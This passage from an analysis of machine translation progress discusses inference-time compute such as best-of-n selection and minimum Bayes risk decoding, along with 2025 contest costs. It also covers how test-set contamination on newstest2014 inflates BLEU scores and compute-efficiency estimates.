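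Another way to spend more compute is to generate several translations and keep the best according to a quality-estimation model, as TahomaMT did. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which eleven teams in the 2025 contest reported using, instead keeps the translation most similar to the others. Generating k translations takes k times the compute, so a 12B model can produce only two in the compute that a 27B model needs for one, with little left over for choosing between them. TranslateGemma's team instead spent the compute for 128 attempts while preparing the training data, so that users would not have to spend it on every translation.

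The benefit is hard to measure when the selection method resembles the metric. Cohere offers an "agentic" version of its translator that takes extra steps to improve a translation. These steps raised its score from the language-model judge by 0.8 points but its xCOMET score by only 0.1. Its scores for following a glossary and handling long texts fell.

In the 2025 contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used reasoning, generated 16.4 million tokens for the main test set at a cost of $251, while GPT-4.1 generated 3.5 million for $32. Neither company discloses its model's size, so these token counts can't be converted to FLOPs. The open model Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, used about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOPs to read and write 5.9 million tokens. That is more than the 1.8 × 10^17 FLOPs, by operation count, needed to train the base Transformer to Seq2Seq's level.

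### Old test sets in the training data

Having a current model translate newstest2014 may not reliably show how much training compute it takes to reach 34.8 or 39.9 BLEU, because the test set and its reference translations have been public since 2014 and developers of language models collect training text from the web. If a model has seen the references during training, which is known as contamination, its score partly reflects memory.

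BLEU is especially vulnerable because a reference reproduced from memory gets full marks. Suppose that a model would score 34.8 on text it had not seen, and that it has memorized 5 per cent of the references, or about 150 of the 3,003 sentences. Its score rises by roughly:

0.05 × (100 − 34.8) = 3.3 points

Memorizing 150 test sentences would raise a language model's score by as much as the base Transformer gained over the last four fifths of its training. At that rate of improvement, the model would appear to need only a fifth as much compute to reach a given score. This error would raise the efficiency factor, because the older systems trained on fixed corpora that the organisers had prepared before the test and so would not share it.

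Removing copies of the test file from the training data might not remove all the reference texts. For the half of newstest2014 that was first written in French, the reference is the original story, which was on a news site before the test set existed. A language model could have been trained on that copy. Developers can search their training data for matching passages, but outsiders usually can't check the result.

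Contamination could also distort the relationship between compute and quality. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training text, so their scores on an old test could rise faster with scale than their ability to translate. The efficiency factor would then appear to grow with compute even without better methods.

For the 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues collected recent texts, including news from February 2025 and social media posts from March and April, and commissioned new translations. All the texts were originally written in the source language, so the references could not already have been online as news stories. The organisers also chose harder texts where they had enough material, because current systems translate ordinary ones so well. Cohere had the same difficulty with its training data, because after the first stage of training its model translated more than 90 per cent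 of the documents without a major error.

New test sets make current scores more trustworthy, but a score on the 2025 test can't be compared with 34.8 BLEU on newstest2014. To compare old and new models, researchers could retrain Seq2Seq and the Transformer on their original data and have them translate a new English-French test set alongside current models. Each comparison would need a recent test set, because the organisers publish the texts, references and judgements after the contest, and later models may train on those too.
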